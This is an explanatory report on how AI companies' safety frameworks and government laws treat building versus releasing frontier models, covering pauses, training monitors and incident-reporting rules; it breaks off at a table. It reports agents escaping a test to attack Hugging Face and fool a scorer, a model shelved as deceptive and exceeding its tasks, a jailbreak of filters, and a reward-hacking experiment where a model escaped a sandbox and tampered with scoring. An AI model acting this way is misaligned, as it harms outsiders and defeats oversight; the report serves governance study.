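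If a developer also withholds a model from internal use, it addresses the AI Futures Project's main worry but gives up months of faster research while its competitors continue. It also learns less about the model, since supervised internal work can reveal bad behaviour that tests miss. Anthropic adopted a mild version of this policy in November 2026. Its chief executive, Amodei (2026), announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into more capable AI. Anthropic had also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. He called six weeks very substantial in a race where leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*).

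In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) replied for the AI Futures Project that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. The US lead over China is much shorter than that, so he thinks an international agreement is probably necessary. Amodei considers a pause in AI development infeasible and undesirable. They disagree mainly about how long it would take to make advanced AI safe, and a delay of a few weeks is useful only if that time is fairly short.

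Limited release suits dangers that a small group of experts can find and fix. Mozilla's engineers could judge Mythos Preview's findings about Firefox without millions of people trying the model. Limited release works less well for diffuse social harms, since a few dozen software companies would probably never notice that a model encourages lonely people to quit their jobs. The AI Futures Project guesses that limited release misses most of the benefits of public release, including wider awareness of what AI can do. Limited release also gives the developer's chosen partners an advantage over everyone else. Schneier on Security's *Mythos Sets the World on Edge* proposes reducing these problems with independent audits, mandatory publication of overall performance figures, and funded access for academic and civil-society researchers.

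A developer can also combine public and limited release, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Ordinary users can then reveal everyday faults while filters block most hacking. But this depends on the filters working, and someone found a way around Fable 5's within days of the launch.

In a footnote, the AI Futures Project suggests that once models can nearly or fully automate AI research, developers release each one publicly before using it for that research, reversing the usual order. People would discover its faults in lower-stakes work before it could influence a successor. But rivals would get the model before its developer could use it for research, so a company would be unlikely to do this unless its competitors had to do the same.

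## How developers separate building from releasing

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have each published a policy that links what a model can do to what the company must do next. Some conditions apply to releasing a model, and others to building it or letting staff use it. METR introduced the idea in 2023, according to its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, and Anthropic published the first such policy that September. The policies are voluntary, and OpenAI describes how it meets its legal duties in a separate document, its *Frontier Governance Framework*. All three policies address dangers, mostly very severe ones, that come from a model's abilities, so they don't cover the turbines in Southaven or the labelling in Kenya.

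### OpenAI's High and Critical thresholds

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (15 April 2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI that speeds up AI research. It concerns harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. In each area, a model reaches the "High" threshold if it makes an existing danger much greater, and the "Critical" threshold if it could create an unprecedented kind of threat.

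A model rated High for hacking can attack reasonably well-defended targets from start to finish, or find and exploit useful flaws automatically. A model rated Critical can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or invent and carry out a new kind of attack given only a broad goal.

Once a model reaches the High threshold, OpenAI must strengthen security while development continues and have safeguards against misuse ready before offering the model to outsiders. If the model is High in hacking, OpenAI also needs safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour before large-scale internal deployment. That condition does not automatically apply to a model that is High in AI research, although such a model would presumably do most of its work inside the company. Reaching High in AI research brings only stronger security and possibly a report on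 misalignment safeguards.

If a model reaches the Critical level, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards and security controls, whether or not it plans to release the model. In 2025, OpenAI had no model at this level and had not specified them.

A Safety Advisory Group of OpenAI leaders reviews the evidence and makes recommendations. The chief executive or a designee then decides. OpenAI's leadership appoints the group's members and can act without consulting them. A board committee oversees these decisions, and the board can reverse them.

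### Anthropic's thresholds and Risk Reports

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July 2026 and has four thresholds:

- helping people with basic technical training to make known chemical or biological weapons
- replacing the rare experts whom a team would need to develop new ones
- having enough access and independence to carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely
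- automating research, or dramatically speeding it up, in fields such as AI itself

None of them concerns hacking, although Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from the public because of its hacking ability.

A model can cross the research threshold if AI progress doubles in speed, AI plausibly caused a substantial part of the increase, and further acceleration looks likely. Anthropic defines doubling as two years of ordinary progress in one year. METR's November estimate for Anthropic ranges from below this rate to above it.

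For each threshold, Anthropic describes what it plans to do itself and the stricter measures it thinks the whole industry should take. For automated research, the industry recommendations include security at roughly RAND's SL4 and controls to stop even a company's chief executive from getting around its rules on internal use. Anthropic does not promise to meet these recommendations alone. Its earlier policy committed it to keeping the risk from its own models acceptable regardless of what competitors did, but Anthropic dropped that commitment in version 3.0, in February 2026.

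Anthropic's firmest remaining duties are to publish. It must issue a Risk Report every three to six months, covering its public models and any internal model that poses significantly greater risks of misalignment or automated research than those in earlier reports. If it identifies such an internal model between reports, it has 30 days to publish an analysis, and staff may already be using the model by then.

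Anthropic promises to delay development only for models past the research threshold, and only in two situations. In the first, it has a clear lead over its competitors and can't yet make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. In the second, every competitor with such a model can make that case and Anthropic's own protections are weaker. Otherwise, it says it "would strongly consider pausing".

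The chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the risk assessment is adequate and whether to proceed. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. If the case for proceeding depends heavily on a comparison with rivals' models, the board and the trust must also approve the report.

### Google DeepMind's capability levels

Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, published on 17 April 2026, sets "critical capability levels" for weapons, hacking, harmful manipulation and AI research, with lower "tracked" levels for some dangers. A model reaches the hacking level when it gives enough help with high-impact attacks to cause severe additional harm.

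Google DeepMind recommends "Security Level 2+" for the weights of such a model. This is RAND's SL2 with extra measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers. Google DeepMind accepts that states might want the model too, but argues that society could adapt after a theft, partly through automated defence, and that stronger security would hold back innovation too much. The argument depends on defenders installing fixes quickly, which hospitals often can't do.

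Google DeepMind recommends SL3 for a model that substantially speeds up AI research and SL4 for one that can fully automate a research team's work. For both kinds of model, it also requires safeguards before "high-risk" internal deployment, but not for further training. Under the framework, only inadequate security could make continued training unacceptable, and the company can accept a lower security level than it recommends, for instance if that matches the protection other developers give to similar models.

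The framework leaves the decision to "the appropriate governance function" without naming a person or committee.

### Why release and capability trigger different measures

All three companies base their safeguards on what each kind of harm requires. Outsiders need access to a model to get its help with an attack, so filters against misuse become necessary when the company offers the model to them. A thief needs only the model's weights, so security has to be in place as soon as they are worth stealing, which may be halfway through training. A model acting on its own needs permissions and connections to do damage, so that risk depends on what staff let it do. If the company has no safeguards good enough for a model's abilities, it has to stop training.

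Google DeepMind, which states the division most plainly, requires safeguards against misuse "only for external deployment, not internal deployment or further development", but its security requirement applies to the weights wherever they are. In effect, the companies have accepted METR's argument that merely possessing a powerful model can endanger the public.

This reasoning mostly leaves out employees, who have access to models before release, often with fewer filters. Google DeepMind thinks background checks and access restrictions are enough for now to prevent misuse by its staff. Anthropic's industry recommendations cover malicious insiders in detail, but only for models that can automate research.

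Testing also doesn't fit the scheme well, because a model under test is neither on sale nor doing the company's work. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol High for hacking, not Critical, according to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Development could therefore continue, and the rule about a model's own misbehaviour applied to large-scale internal deployment. Some of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on Sol during a test. OpenAI's security controls for High models included isolating their work, but that isolation failed.

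### One invented model under three policies

Suppose a developer is halfway through training a model called Heron when it becomes able to find and exploit unknown flaws in reasonably well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI would rate it High, and it would reach Google DeepMind's hacking level if the likely damage were severe enough.

| Policy | The day Heron crosses the threshold | Before staff use it | Before release |
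|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | High security controls; work begins on safeguards; training can continue | For large-scale use, safeguards against Heron's own misbehaviour | Safeguards against misuse, which leadership must approve |
| Anthropic | No specific duty, because there is no hacking threshold | None for hacking; a published analysis within 30 days of finding a significantly greater risk of sabotage or automated research | A published analysis if Heron is significantly more capable than earlier models; none of the conditions is about hacking |
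| Google DeepMind | A response plan; Security Level 2+ for the weights, or security it judges adequate | No safeguards against misuse; a risk review of high-risk uses if Heron can also evade basic oversight | Safeguards against misuse, with a written safety case and internal approval |

If Heron could do the same to many of the best-protected critical systems, OpenAI would have to stop developing it. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have no higher hacking threshold, so their requirements would stay the same.

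Anthropic would probably still add hacking filters before a public release, as it did with Fable 5, and it could decide not to release Heron to the public at all. It would base these decisions on its other rules and its own judgement, not on this policy.

The table also assumes that the developer notices when the model gains the ability. OpenAI tests a model partway through development only if its forecasts suggest that the model could pose a severe risk before release. Google DeepMind's full assessment is due before the first external deployment, though the company checks some earlier versions for large gains in ability. If a developer tested every four weeks and the ability was equally likely to appear at any time, Heron would have it for two weeks on average before the next test. During that time, its weights might have only the security meant for a weaker model.

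### OpenAI's pause over Astra

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra, a model it was still developing. It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements and extended monitoring to everything Astra did as an agent, including in training and tests.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, describes a wider slowdown, which the company attributed to Astra and the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI had paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards successful behaviour, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold while staff tried smaller ones. OpenAI had moved some work on Astra to more secure environments and resumed it, giving priority to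 safety research, but a significant amount remained paused.

On 1 September OpenAI concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* calls it the first model designated Critical.

Whether OpenAI followed its own halt rule is debatable. The rule requires development to stop until OpenAI has specified good enough standards. OpenAI arguably complied, because it wrote new security requirements within days and stopped the work that didn't meet them. But some of Astra's training continued while OpenAI was still working out those requirements, and a stricter reader could say that all of the training should have stopped until they were finished. In 2025 OpenAI had also expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. It was still promising the update in mid-August 2026, and on 1 September it made the Critical designation under the old version.

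OpenAI also made one model's release conditional on safety tests. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that the company had dropped the planned October release of a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests. According to the Wall Street Journal, it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks. OpenAI released another version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

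The shelving is good evidence that an internal test can lead a company to drop a product. It doesn't show that the company would be as ready to stop using a model internally, because a model that tends to exceed its instructions can still be valuable for research. That tendency would also be more dangerous inside the company, where agents often have wider permissions.

### Monitoring during training and tests

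Before the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI focused its monitoring on internal deployment and its largest training runs, which it considered the riskiest work. The new rules cover all reinforcement learning and all tests in which a model at least as capable as Sol uses tools. For Astra, they cover any use of the model with tools.

The system first runs simple detectors on the model's internal activity at every token it produces, and passes anything worrying to more powerful automated investigators. These examine the model's actions, its available reasoning and the whole sequence of events for signs of data theft, unauthorised access or attempts to defeat safeguards. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes. If the system finds a likely breach of an important security boundary, staff then have another 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they are expected to pause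 the work.

In June, by contrast, on-call staff had let a test continue after an alert. Under the new rules, doubt is a reason to stop.

The procedure can still take an hour. That would probably have been fast enough to limit the attack on Hugging Face, where agents took many hours to extend their control. It would have been too slow for the malicious package that Mythos 5 published, which was public for only about an hour.

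日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, describes further measures OpenAI announced in November. OpenAI now trains models without an internet connection and automatically stops the work if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. Research systems can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order, so most of the possible delay comes from noticing a problem and deciding what to do about it.

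Monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the models it covers. If a company is short of chips, this leaves less computing for research, so a competitor that skipped monitoring could run more experiments on the same hardware.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from 18 November, sets out different measures for research, internal deployment and external deployment. It relies mainly on sandboxes during research, on alignment tests and close monitoring during internal use, and on protection against misuse and misalignment at scale after release. Research now has its own safeguards, whereas the 2025 framework concentrated on deployment.

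OpenAI has gone further in its recommendations. In September, it argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that a developer should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a "safety case", an evidence-based argument of the kind used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI calls this an aspiration and says it is hard to be as rigorous about AI because new abilities can appear unexpectedly.

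### Anthropic's changes in August

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) describes a similar slowdown. Anthropic paused outside hacking tests of unreleased models and briefly paused its own. For several weeks, it also paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments, the sets of practice tasks in which models learn. Most had resumed by the end of August, but some still needed a manual review or a better monitor.

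Anthropic's new monitor for tests checks for attempts to escape or unexpected internet access. When it detects either, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Blocking the action is safer than sending an alert half an hour later, provided that the monitor recognises the attempt. The company uses a modified version during training, because a model that loses rewards whenever the monitor catches it might learn to avoid being caught.

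Anthropic also asked every outside organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced hacking safeguards to follow new rules:

- Run tests in a secure sandbox that, by default, has no internet access, and check the configuration before each test.
- Have the model try to escape beforehand, under close supervision and without internet access.
- Confirm that each task is solvable.
- Tell the model what it must not do, instead of making claims about its surroundings.
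- Monitor each run and stop it if the model goes out of bounds.

Each of these addresses something that went wrong in the summer. For example, impossible tasks had dominated the message board at OpenAI, and Anthropic's models had been falsely told that they had no internet access. The instruction "You should not access the internet" still applies if somebody leaves the connection open.

Anthropic had begun some of its work on training earlier. In February it discarded three days of Mythos Preview's training after signs of reward hacking, in which a model earns rewards without doing the task. In April it froze changes to its training environments for about a month and flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems, including broken tasks and tasks that allowed cheating.

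To see what such flaws could do, Anthropic trained a model on 80 environments that allowed cheating. It then tested the model in simulations based partly on the summer's incidents, with another model generating the results of its actions. The model broke out of a simulated sandbox, attacked simulated companies, tampered with its own scoring, and gave advice on biological weapons to satisfy a grader. Anthropic's public models, and the same model before this training, did not misbehave to the same degree.

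The experiment used a high concentration of bad environments, so it overstates the effect a few of them would have in an ordinary training run. It still gives developers a good reason to set conditions on training as well as on release. A developer can repair a broken environment found during training, but if it discovers the resulting habit only in the finished model, it may have to retrain the model or not release it.

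### Anthropic's November delay

On 30 November, Amodei announced a delay of at least six weeks to Anthropic's next large training run, which moved its start to January. He said the company would use the time to improve security and alignment, and that no incident had prompted the delay. Research on smaller models continued. Anthropic also paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved, so it was applying separate conditions to building and releasing.

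The trial 14-day wait before using a new model for capabilities research applies between building the model and releasing it. The wait gives staff more time to find a fault before the fault affects a successor model than the 24-hour review of Mythos Preview did, but it restricts only capabilities research.

Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, or about 5% to 7% of the delay. This is plausible if researchers keep finding improvements during the wait and put them into the delayed run. But the estimate comes from a forecasting model, and a small change in the forecasters' assumptions about research on smaller models could change it considerably.

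If Anthropic used the six weeks to make its weights much harder to steal, however, the next model would be safer even if it arrived almost as soon as it would have without the delay. The estimate is a stronger objection to the hope that such a delay will give the rest of society time to prepare.

### Companies judging themselves

The most common criticism of these policies is that each company writes its own rules, decides whether it has met them and can change them. OpenAI's chief executive can overrule the Safety Advisory Group, for example. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an independent analysis, welcomes the new tracked levels but finds the governance section thin and external accountability limited. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, argues that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because OpenAI doesn't say how confident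 it must be that its safeguards work.

The companies have also revised their rules often. Anthropic's policy has had nine versions since September 2023, five between February and July 2026. Google DeepMind's *The Frontier Safety Framework* lists four versions since May 2024. Many of the changes were small or made the rules stricter. In April, for instance, Anthropic gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request an outside review. But in July it changed the research threshold so that a company doesn't cross it if progress stays at a constant pace, even when AI makes research dramatically faster than it would otherwise be. Anthropic reasoned that progress would then probably continue at the same pace. The argument is reasonable, but Anthropic both approved the change and benefits from it.

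Each policy also lets the company consider what rivals have released. If a rival releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own. It must first confirm the facts, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase overall risk, and announce it, and it must stay more protective than the rival. Google DeepMind can take other public models into account when it judges whether its safeguards are adequate. Suppose two companies protect their models at level 10 on an invented scale, and a rival releases one protected at level 6. The first company might move to 7 and the second to 6. Neither change would add much risk beyond what the rival's model already posed, but the industry's protection would have fallen.

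The companies reply that fixed promises by a single developer can make matters worse. Anthropic argues that if a careful company stops while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace, and the careful one can no longer do safety research at the frontier. Google DeepMind likewise says some measures have much less social value unless the whole industry adopts them. The companies also say they need to revise the rules as they learn. When Anthropic (2026) introduced version 3.0 of its policy, it said two years of experience had revealed the old policy's benefits and shortcomings.

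GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance, partly accepts this reply in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. It thinks being honest about constraints is better than keeping commitments that a company won't follow in practice, and it values the new Risk Reports. But the reports still depend largely on what Anthropic says about itself, and GovAI worries that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

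The events of 2026 give some support to both sides. Anthropic delayed a training run and stopped general releases although no incident had forced it to, and OpenAI gave up a planned product. Companies acting only for show would probably have given up less. But OpenAI extended its monitoring to tests only after its agents had broken into another company, and its written policy had not required it to do so sooner.

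Anthropic has added some outside checks. About once a year, it must commission a review of whether it followed its procedures. It must also have an outside expert review any Risk Report that covers a model past the research threshold and leaves out information a reader would need to judge the risk. The reviewers can publish their disagreements, but they can't stop a training run.

None of the three companies argues that its own policy is enough. Anthropic thinks third parties should ideally decide which developers must make a case for safety and whether that case is adequate. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, from October 2026, recommends that governments strengthen public institutions so that these can test models before deployment. OpenAI also wants governments to help slow frontier AI development by changing companies' incentives and making the companies easier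 to monitor.

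## How governments separate building from releasing

Most AI laws apply when a company offers a system to other people. A few also put duties on a developer while its model is still inside the company.

| Law | In force | What triggers its main duties |
|---|---|---|
| China's generative AI measures | Since 15 August 2023 | Offering a service to the public in mainland China |
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Since 2 August 2025 | Placing a model on the EU market |
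| California's SB 53 | Since 1 January 2026 | Training a large enough model, with further duties at release |
| New York's RAISE Act | From 1 January 2027 | Much the same as California's |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Signed 6 July 2026 | Much the same, with yearly outside audits |

### Laws that start at the market

The EU's AI Act has two exclusions for work that comes before a product. Article 2(6) excludes systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a system or model reaches the market or goes into service. Someone who trains the hiring tool described earlier, tries it on old résumés and then deletes it has no obligations under the Act, though other EU law, such as data protection, still applies.

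Article 2(8) does not exclude testing in real-world conditions, meaning temporary trials outside a laboratory or simulation. If the builder tried the tool on people applying for actual jobs, Article 60 would require an approved test plan, the applicants' informed consent and a way to reverse the tool's decisions. The hacking tests of 2026 don't fit this rule well, because the Act defines real-world testing as a trial planned to gather data. An agent that escapes from a simulation therefore probably doesn't turn an excluded test into a real-world one.

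"Putting into service" includes a developer's own use of a system, so a developer who used the hiring tool at his own workplace would come under the Act's rules for high-risk systems even without selling it. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing those rules. They cover systems with a particular purpose, while the separate rules for general-purpose models start only when the developer places the model on the market.

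China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services* use a simpler test, which is whether a service is offered to the public in mainland China. Article 2 exempts companies, universities and other bodies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public. Once a developer launches a public service, the measures also apply to how it built the model. For example, it must have used training data from lawful sources and respected intellectual property rights. A Chinese developer that trained a model on pirated books and kept it in-house would not break the measures, though it could still break copyright law.

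Both laws are suited to addressing harms from applications, such as a biased hiring decision, but they do little about a stolen model or an agent that attacks someone during a test.

### How EU law reaches back into development

The AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model has such risk if training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in the American state laws. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that the model will meet it, which can be before training ends. The developer must also test the model, protect the model and its computers against attack, report serious incidents, and reduce risks that come from developing the model as well as from selling or using it.

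A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains how to comply with the EU AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, and Meta refused. Signatories agree to run lighter tests at chosen points during development and to continue developing a model only if they judge its risks acceptable. They must also protect against insiders and against models that try to copy themselves out of the developer's systems. When a model reaches the market, the developer sends the European Commission a report that describes, among other things, how it has used the model to build or oversee other models. Maheshwari and colleagues read the Code as requiring developers to plan for the risks of internal use and report on them.

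But the Code gets its legal force from the Act, whose duties fall on companies that place models on the market. Those duties clearly apply to a developer preparing a product, but it is much less certain that they apply to a model its developer never means to release, such as the research model that led the attack on Hugging Face. A recital, one of the explanatory passages before the Act's articles, says the duties shouldn't apply to a model used for "purely internal processes" that aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. An internal model that writes most of the code for a public chatbot might count as essential to that product, while one that only designs experiments might not.

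The research exclusion adds to the doubt that Pistillo raised. A company has a stronger claim to the exclusion the more completely it devotes a model to research, but Stix and the AI Futures Project worry most about a model that does only AI research.

Under the Act's timetable, the Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

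### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 treats building and releasing AI separately (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The law covers "frontier developers", who have trained or begun training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. A "large" frontier developer also had more than $500 million in revenue the year before, including its affiliates' revenue.

Under this California law, a catastrophic risk can come from a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a model. By including storage, California accepts METR's point that a model can endanger people even while it is stored and unused. The law defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, other than one that mainly develops or tests it, so giving a model to an outside tester doesn't count as a release.

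Some duties apply only when a developer deploys a model. It must then publish a transparency report, and a system card is enough if it contains the required information. A large developer has three main duties that don't depend on release:

- It must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework has to explain how the company secures unreleased weights, reviews its safeguards before using a model extensively inside the company, and manages the danger of a model getting around oversight.
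- It must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months.
- It must not make materially false statements about how it follows its framework.

SB 53 requires large developers to have a plan for the security of internal deployments and to carry it out. The law was already in force in July, when Booth wrote that no laws governed this security, so that claim was too strong. But the law doesn't set a standard for the plan, so a company that wrote a weak one and followed it would comply. According to CalMatters (2025), the law also protects employees who report dangers, if their work involves assessing the risk of critical safety incidents. This could be important for internal models, since employees may be the only witnesses.

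Because of the revenue test, a developer that releases nothing can avoid some of the rules. Safe Superintelligence, which plans no product before its final one, presumably earns far less than $500 million. If it trained a model above the computing threshold, it would have to report critical safety incidents but wouldn't need a framework or have to send summaries of internal risk. A company with large sales would have to meet both requirements for the same model.

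New York's final law, which the governor signed in March 2026, uses the same thresholds. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Wiley Rein, describes the main differences, including a shorter deadline for reporting incidents. One of the law's duties applies directly to building. Under the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), a large developer may not "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement. The statement gives the company's names, addresses and major owners, so filing it registers the company without checking the model's safety. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) reports that the state opened its registration website on 10 November.

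An earlier print of the New York bill, on the New York State Senate website, would have gone much further than the final law. It prohibited any deployment that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and it defined "deploy" to include a developer's own use of a model, apart from training and testing. It also required anyone planning to become a large developer to have a safety protocol before training the model. Fines could have reached $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, compared with $1 million and $3 million in the final law. For a company that only just counts as large, $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue.

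Illinois follows the same template but adds independent audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) explains that auditors will check each year whether companies comply with their own standards. New York had passed a similar requirement but dropped it during negotiations. An audit can catch a company that breaks its own rules on internal use, but it can't fix rules that are too weak.

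### Would OpenAI have had to report the Hugging Face incident?

Booth reported that OpenAI had no legal duty to disclose its agents' attack on Hugging Face. He wrote that California and New York require disclosure only if an incident could kill or badly injure over 50 people, or destroy property worth over $1 billion. Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a think tank on AI law, told him that with such high thresholds, "only the most grievous incidents will actually be reported".

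Only California's law was in force in July. New York State Senate's *Definitions* (2026) uses the same test, which includes four kinds of "critical safety incident":

| Kind of incident | Harm it requires | The Hugging Face incident |
|---|---|---|
| Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, or changes or takes them | Any death or bodily injury | No reported injury |
| A catastrophic risk becomes real | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage | Far below this |
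| A developer loses control of a model | Any death or bodily injury | OpenAI lost control, but there was no reported injury |
| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring | None, but the behaviour must demonstrate a materially higher catastrophic risk | Arguable |

Booth's threshold therefore applies to one of the four kinds of incident. A single injury is enough for two of the others, and deception can qualify even if it harms nobody.

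This case counts as deception under the law only if it meets three conditions. First, the model must have used deceptive techniques against its developer to get around controls or monitoring. OpenAI's agents mostly used software flaws to escape, which is evasion but not obviously deception. However, they attacked Hugging Face to fool the test's scorer, and a lawyer could argue that the scorer was a form of monitoring. Second, the deception must have happened outside a test designed to provoke it. This condition is probably met, because ExploitGym was designed to provoke hacking only against the machines in the exercise. Third, the behaviour must demonstrate a materially higher risk of a catastrophe on the scale of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The law lists unsupervised cyberattacks as a danger, but this one did limited damage.

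OpenAI probably had no duty to report, as Booth concluded, though the question is closer than he suggests. The same gap applies to smaller incidents. Booth mentions that Anthropic discovered an internal deployment of Mythos had gained unauthorised access when the model emailed a researcher. Nobody was hurt, so that incident too would be reportable only as deception.

If California law had required a report, OpenAI would have had 15 days from discovering the incident to file it. On 20 July, OpenAI linked its agents to the attack, and it announced this the next day, well within the limit. Under the New York State Senate's *Reporting* (2026), developers will have 72 hours from when they know enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred.

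Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act, said on X that the version the legislature passed would have required disclosure. He blamed the change on lobbying, including by OpenAI and the investor Andreessen Horowitz. The earlier print of the bill makes his claim about disclosure plausible. Its definition of "safety incidents" included a model acting on its own other than at a user's request, and a critical failure of technical controls, if either gave demonstrable evidence of a higher risk of critical harm. OpenAI's agents did the first and caused the second. A rule like that might also have applied to the events of 4 July, when the agents' activity crashed the package service. A report within 72 hours would have reached the state by 7 July, four days before the main intrusion began, though officials might not have understood it in time, since OpenAI's own staff didn't.

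The argument that OpenAI had a duty to report is stronger under EU law than under California law. The Code of Practice calls on signatories to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model within five days of learning of the model's role. But most of the agents ran on the unreleased research model, which may fall outside the Act. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had become publicly available two days before the main intrusion. If OpenAI was also selling Sol in the EU by then, there is a fairly strong case that those agents' involvement triggered a duty to report. China's 2023 measures would not have required a Chinese developer in OpenAI's position to report anything about a model it had never offered to the public, although general cybersecurity rules might have.

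Ordinary data-breach laws usually put the duty to report on the organisation that lost the data. Hugging Face could report an attack, but it didn't know whose agents were responsible.

Even legally required reports would stay largely secret. California and New York both exempt incident reports and internal-use summaries from their public records laws. California will publish anonymised totals from January 2027, and New York from January 2028. The exemptions protect companies' security but would leave a future victim with little information. Members of the public can also report incidents, and the official form must ask whether an incident involved a developer's internal use of a model.

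### The June 2026 export controls

The US government's most forceful intervention targeted models that Anthropic had already released. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 came out on 9 June 2026. On 12 June, the government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic could not suspend access for foreign nationals alone, so it disabled both models for all customers, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Its other models stayed available. Chow (2026), in *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic's newest AI models over security risks*, calls the order the first export control to target specific AI models.

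The order did not give detailed reasons. Officials were mainly concerned about a "jailbreak", a way around Fable 5's safeguards that researchers at Amazon had found. According to FOX Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, administration officials said the method gave access to the full hacking ability of the stronger model and that Anthropic had dismissed their concerns. A source close to the company denied this and said the first call contained no details, only a request to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes.

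Anthropic said the demonstration it reviewed found only a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find. Officials were asking whether the safeguards could fail, while Anthropic was asking whether the failure gave attackers anything new, so both could be right. Anthropic later added filters that send more cybersecurity requests to a weaker model. This suggests there was something to fix, though a company would accept a few unnecessary filters to get its main product back.

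The government let selected American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted all the controls on 30 June, after 18 days. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* that Anthropic agreed in exchange to look for security risks, help develop standards for future models and report malicious activity. The Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, said his department could reimpose the restrictions.

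The order did not stop Anthropic from training models, but it did affect work inside the company because it covered foreign employees. Under US export rules, showing controlled technology to a foreign national in an American office can count as an export. The order therefore divided staff by nationality, regardless of what they were using the model for. An American employee could in principle have kept using Mythos 5 to build its successor, while a foreign colleague could not have used it even to study its faults. *Beware delaying public deployment* says that the control did not delay development but may have delayed internal deployment. This is one outsider's opinion, but it fits the order's terms.

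President Trump signed an executive order in June that set up a voluntary programme in which developers offer the government a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to trusted partners, according to Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. A review under the programme comes before even a limited release, but it can start after the developer's staff have begun using the model. If the programme had existed in the spring, a 30-day review of Mythos Preview would have begun around 8 March, 12 days after Anthropic's staff started using it.

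Anthropic agrees that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but wants the law to set out a transparent process. *Fable's Return and Fallout*, from DeepLearning.AI, also asks for predictable rules. It discloses that DeepLearning.AI's founder sits on Amazon's board. Some European lawmakers called Washington's power over access a "kill switch" and wanted the EU to have its own AI. A country that builds its own frontier model for this reason adds another developer, with its own tests, staff and weights to protect.

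### Proposals in Congress and Amodei's outline

By early December 2026, members of Congress had made three major proposals to regulate frontier AI. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None is law, and none would override stronger state laws. In November, Amodei published his own outline for legislation in the essay that announced Anthropic's training delay.

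| Proposal | Distinctive measures | Where they act |
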